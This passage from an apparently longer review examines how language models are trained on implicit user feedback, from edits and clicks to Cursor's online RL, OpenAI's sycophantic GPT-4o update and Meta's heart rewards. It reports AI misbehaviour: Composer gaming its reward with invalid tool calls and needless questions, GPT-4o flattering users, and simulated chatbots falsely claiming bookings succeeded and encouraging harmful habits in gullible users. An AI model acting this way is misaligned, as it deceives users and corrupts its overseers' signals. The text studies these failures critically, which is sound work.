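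Even less deliberate signals may help. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 crowd workers. Using these signals raised the accuracy of predicting the workers' preferred answers from 55% to 64%, with mouse movements contributing more than gaze.

### Learning from edits

An edit is more informative than a copy because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework that infers the preferences behind a user's edits and applies them to later drafts. PRELUDE did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user.

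Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one user edit supplies three kinds of training data. The edited text is a demonstration for SFT. The draft and the edited text form a preference pair. The amount of editing is a penalty that a model can learn to predict and a policy can learn to reduce.

User edits can supply demonstrations, preference pairs or an edit distance to minimise, but each use has a weakness. A hurried user may fix only the worst sentence, so the edited text can still be a poor demonstration. A preference pair needs only the edit to be an improvement, but the usual loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which Pukdee and colleagues warned may not suit edits. Edit distance measures how much text changed, not how much the change mattered. Correcting a wrong dose might take one keystroke, while changing the tone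 of a letter could take a hundred.

Misra and colleagues give a condition under which edits do fit Bradley-Terry. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the chance that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that best balances low editing costs against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The condition is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

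If the best policy would write version A twice as often as version B, users must be twice as likely to change B into A as A into B. Let $c(y)$ be the average cost of editing $y$. Since $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{-c/\beta}$, the odds that $y'$ appears in the data as the edited version of $y$, and not the other way round, are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x,y')} = e^{(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta}.$$

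This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $-c/\beta$. The condition implies that people agree most about the edits that save the most work. Real users probably don't behave like this. Almost everyone would correct a wrong dose, even though the edit is tiny, but they might disagree about whether a long letter needed a different tone.

In experiments with simulated users, no single kind of data was reliably sufficient. Misra and colleagues trained several policies, each using the users' edits in a different way, and had an algorithm choose among them based on how much users edited each policy's drafts. This combination did better than the methods that used one kind of data.

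Edit data also has a version of the missing-negatives problem. Users who leave a draft unchanged may be happy with it, or may have given up and written their own elsewhere, and no edits are recorded in either case.

### Using what people have already published

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses text that people write for one another on review sites and forums to help a reward model judge answers. A language model reads a text, such as a book review, and writes a question that the text would answer. The policy then produces several answers, and a reward model scores them with the original text as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for DPO.

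With 60,000 reference texts, this procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17% to 36%. The same procedure with prompts from UltraFeedback and no reference texts reached 27%. The two versions used different prompts, so the reference texts may not explain the whole difference.

Two further tests isolate their effect better. On 202 pairs of answers, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 6 to 8 percentage points more often when it could see the original text. In an experiment with Goodreads book reviews, the policy also did better when the reward model could see the reviews.

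The method still relies on an existing reward model. It is also hard to tell whether a reference text helps because it reflects the "implicit preferences" in the method's name, since it may help just by containing the right facts. Tan and colleagues found that the number of texts mattered a great deal but their quality made little difference.

### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but they might not have expected anyone to build profiles of them. Jin and colleagues summarised individual users' histories to learn their preferences, such as whether they wanted expert or beginner-level explanations. The researchers suggest privacy-preserving personalisation for future work.

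Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the person has described their job, family or illness. Peng and colleagues say they believe WildChat is properly anonymised and that they added no sensitive information. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research.

The most useful records tend to be the most intrusive. To interpret an edit, a system needs the draft and the request, and the writing assistant in Misra and colleagues' example also draws on the user's existing document and calendar. Much of this may concern other people, who have not agreed to its use. The same is true of an email that someone pastes into a chatbot.

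Chang and colleagues obtained participants' consent and an ethics board's approval before recording gaze and mouse movements. Users would notice a request to turn on a webcam, but a website can track the mouse, which was the more useful of the two signals, without any visible sign.

Asking for consent also affects what a reward model can learn. Lawyers with confidential cases and people worried about a diagnosis are less likely to share their messages in exchange for free access, so the data may contain few of the conversations in which a good answer matters most.

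## Deployed products that learned from user behaviour

A company can train a product's model on users' actions, release the new version to those users, and see what they do next. The clearest large-scale use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a product is for driving routes rather than text.

### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) inferred what travellers care about from the routes they took. The road network had 200 million states, most of them road segments. The data included 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, all taken over two weeks by people using the app's navigation.

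Barnes and colleagues build on the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. Adding up every possible route to a destination is slow, so their method treats the driver as choosing probabilistically for only the next ten steps and assumes the best route after that. It trained 70% faster than the full model and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan this way too, considering nearby options in detail and approximating the rest.

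The fastest route exactly matched the driver's route on 39% of trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 43%, and the learned reward raised it to 50%. Barnes and colleagues report the increase from 43% to 50% as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in fewer cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

Much of the improvement came from giving each link in the road network its own adjustable reward. In the test cities, this link-by-link reward matched 49% of car trips, compared with 46% for a simple formula based on features such as distance and road type. Some of the link rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to give it a large bonus. The bonus improves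 the suggested routes, but it should not be read as a preference for that road.

The test is also partly circular, since some drivers probably took a road because Google Maps told them to. A match with their route therefore doesn't always show what they would have chosen themselves. Barnes and colleagues say that Google Maps applied the method successfully, but their accuracy figures come from recorded trips, not from an experiment in which some users received the new routes.

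IRL suits route planning better than conversation, partly because the app knows the driver's destination and where each turn leads. Skalse and Abate found that mistakes about consequences are among the most damaging. The planner is also limited to real roads, so it can't exploit the reward by inventing a new route. A chatbot usually has to guess what the user is trying to achieve, and it can write text unlike anything in the training data.

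Learning a reward also has a practical advantage over copying drivers' turns. The best turn depends on the destination, so a table of turns would need separate entries for each of 200 million possible destinations. Google can instead calculate each link's reward once, store it, and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route to any destination.

### Coding suggestions that users accept or reject

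Cursor is a code editor with AI features. It has been called Grok Build since November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) how Cursor trained the feature on whether programmers accepted its predictions.

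In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The policy therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 25%. Users' behaviour determines $p$, but Cursor chose the threshold, which depends on how annoying a bad suggestion is compared with how useful a good one is. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

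Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' decisions on its suggestions and trains on those decisions. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Because users judge the current policy's own suggestions, Cursor needs no separate reward model, which removes one cause of over-optimisation, a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

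The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Pressing Tab clearly signals acceptance, but the programmer does it before running the code. Not pressing it is more ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source version of the idea, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds, so a programmer who is interrupted would give the model a negative reward.

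Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

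Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to issue invalid commands to tools, such as the one for reading files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so these failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating them as negative examples.

The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

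Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating with real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for failures that users notice. Users will complain if they receive only questions, but they may be satisfied with code that has a hidden security flaw. Models can also game rewards that don't come from users. Cursor reports that a later version of Composer exploited synthetic tasks whose rewards came from automatic tests.

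### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

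OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2, it explained in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they might have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory could increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

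The order of events and the known appeal of flattery make the thumbs reward a likely contributor, but they don't prove that it caused the flattery, and the size of its effect is unknown. To test this, OpenAI would have had to train another version with every change except the thumbs reward and compare the two. Neither account reports such a test.

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down deliberately, so the episode isn't direct evidence about copies, edits or other implicit feedback. It is relevant to user feedback in general because users were judging answers that flattered them, though paid labellers are susceptible to flattery too.

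The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented than the cause. The company had run A/B tests of the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so an update can easily pass them by flattering users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

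### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, came closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. People using the Meta AI chatbot can hold down a message and react to it with a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive one.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They had chosen hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users staying active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, the reward model's average score predicted the change in the rate of hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95.

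They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Training for all three also used a helpfulness reward learned from preference pairs and a safety reward. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight of hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
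|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

These are relative changes in a rare event. The aggressive version earned about 280 more hearts per million messages than the baseline of roughly 1,000. The moderate version earned 97 more, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

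The word "bye" spread because people often use a heart to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Goodbyes explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so its scores did little to favour accuracy.

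It also tended to penalise justified refusals, as WildReward did before its labels were corrected. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward. The safety score still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

### How training on approval can lead to manipulation

Cheerful goodbyes are fairly harmless. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users to look for more serious consequences.

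Researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to favour the kinds of responses that got a thumbs-up. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues predicted this kind of failure when people see only part of a system's work. In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

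Not every user is likely to reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% did. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the harmful habit in them while giving the other users appropriate advice.

A chatbot can get more approval by giving different users different answers. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, but one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it wants gets 100%. A company watching the average would see approval rise by two points and might take that as an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%.

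Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. A chatbot with access to a user's history has a lot of information about that user, and the same information makes personalisation useful.

The weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the ones who rewarded harmful answers. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or how strongly they would respond. Williams and colleagues judged an experiment with real people too expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn this behaviour, and that some real users probably do reward validation over good advice.

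### When people use a product more than they want to

Feedback can mislead even if nobody is being deceived. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and takes the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth $v$ on average while the user is still interested, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth $W$. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may still carry on, with probability $p$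 each time. The expected number of items and the expected net benefit are

$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self doesn't visit. The table shows three kinds of content with $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
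| More interesting | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes increase viewing by half, but one makes the user better off while the other removes the entire benefit. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no benefit. Anything more compulsive makes the user quit, so the platform would see steady growth followed by a sudden, puzzling collapse.

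The platform in this model tries to maximise the user's benefit but assumes that people do what they want to do, which is also the simplest assumption in IRL. Return visits reveal more about that benefit than long visits do, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. But they show only that the benefit isn't negative. The users in the last two rows of the table would both come back.

The model is a theoretical argument about streams of content, not a measurement of real users. It applies most naturally to companionship and role-play, where Meta's hearts rose most. Someone using a coding assistant generally wants to finish, so a longer session may mean that the assistant keeps failing.

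### How well the countermeasures work

Limiting the weight of user feedback has the best evidence, because Meta tested it on real users. The moderate version avoided the repetitive goodbyes and lost much less helpfulness than the aggressive one. But it gained far fewer hearts and still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards together. They did not test this approach, which resembles that of VARL, which multiplies a learned score by an automatic check.

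Safety training and filters had mixed results in the simulations. Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. But it improved scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

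Another approach is to wait before measuring. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor tracks the share of an agent's code that remains in a project after fixed periods. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of success, such as moving on to the next feature, or failure, such as pasting in an error message. Cursor looks for consistent movement across several such measures instead of optimising one. Code's survival is stronger evidence of quality than a user accepting it at a glance, but code may also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

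OpenAI likewise said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o are a reason to give human judgment more influence, but one episode can't show how often such doubts would be right or how many good updates acting on them would delay.

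Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms need at least a little information beyond ordinary usage data to learn which kinds of content people are glad to have seen. For example, a company could ask some users a week after a conversation whether it had been worth their time. This would require some labelling, as would a survey of users who hadn't copied an answer.

### What uncontrolled deployments cannot show

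If a company releases a new model and watches its ratings, it can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changes. Programmers may learn to write clearer requests, or a new group of users may arrive with easier tasks. Dissatisfied people may also leave. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the others give up on the product, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 70% to 88%, though nobody is happier. A model that keeps learning from its current users will also get no further feedback from the people it served worst.

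Random assignment solves much of this problem, as long as the company also counts the people who leave. It doesn't show which part of an update mattered, unless the versions differ in only one respect, as Meta's did. It also can't correct for a bad measure. OpenAI's A/B test may have accurately shown that users liked the new GPT-4o, but the update was still a mistake. Harm that takes months to appear, or that falls on someone other than the user, won't show up in a short test of user satisfaction.

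None of these companies has published a comparison between a product trained on behaviour and one trained on preference pairs at the same cost. All three of Meta's versions included a helpfulness reward learned from pairs, so its experiment measured the effect of adding hearts to pairs, not of replacing pairs with hearts.
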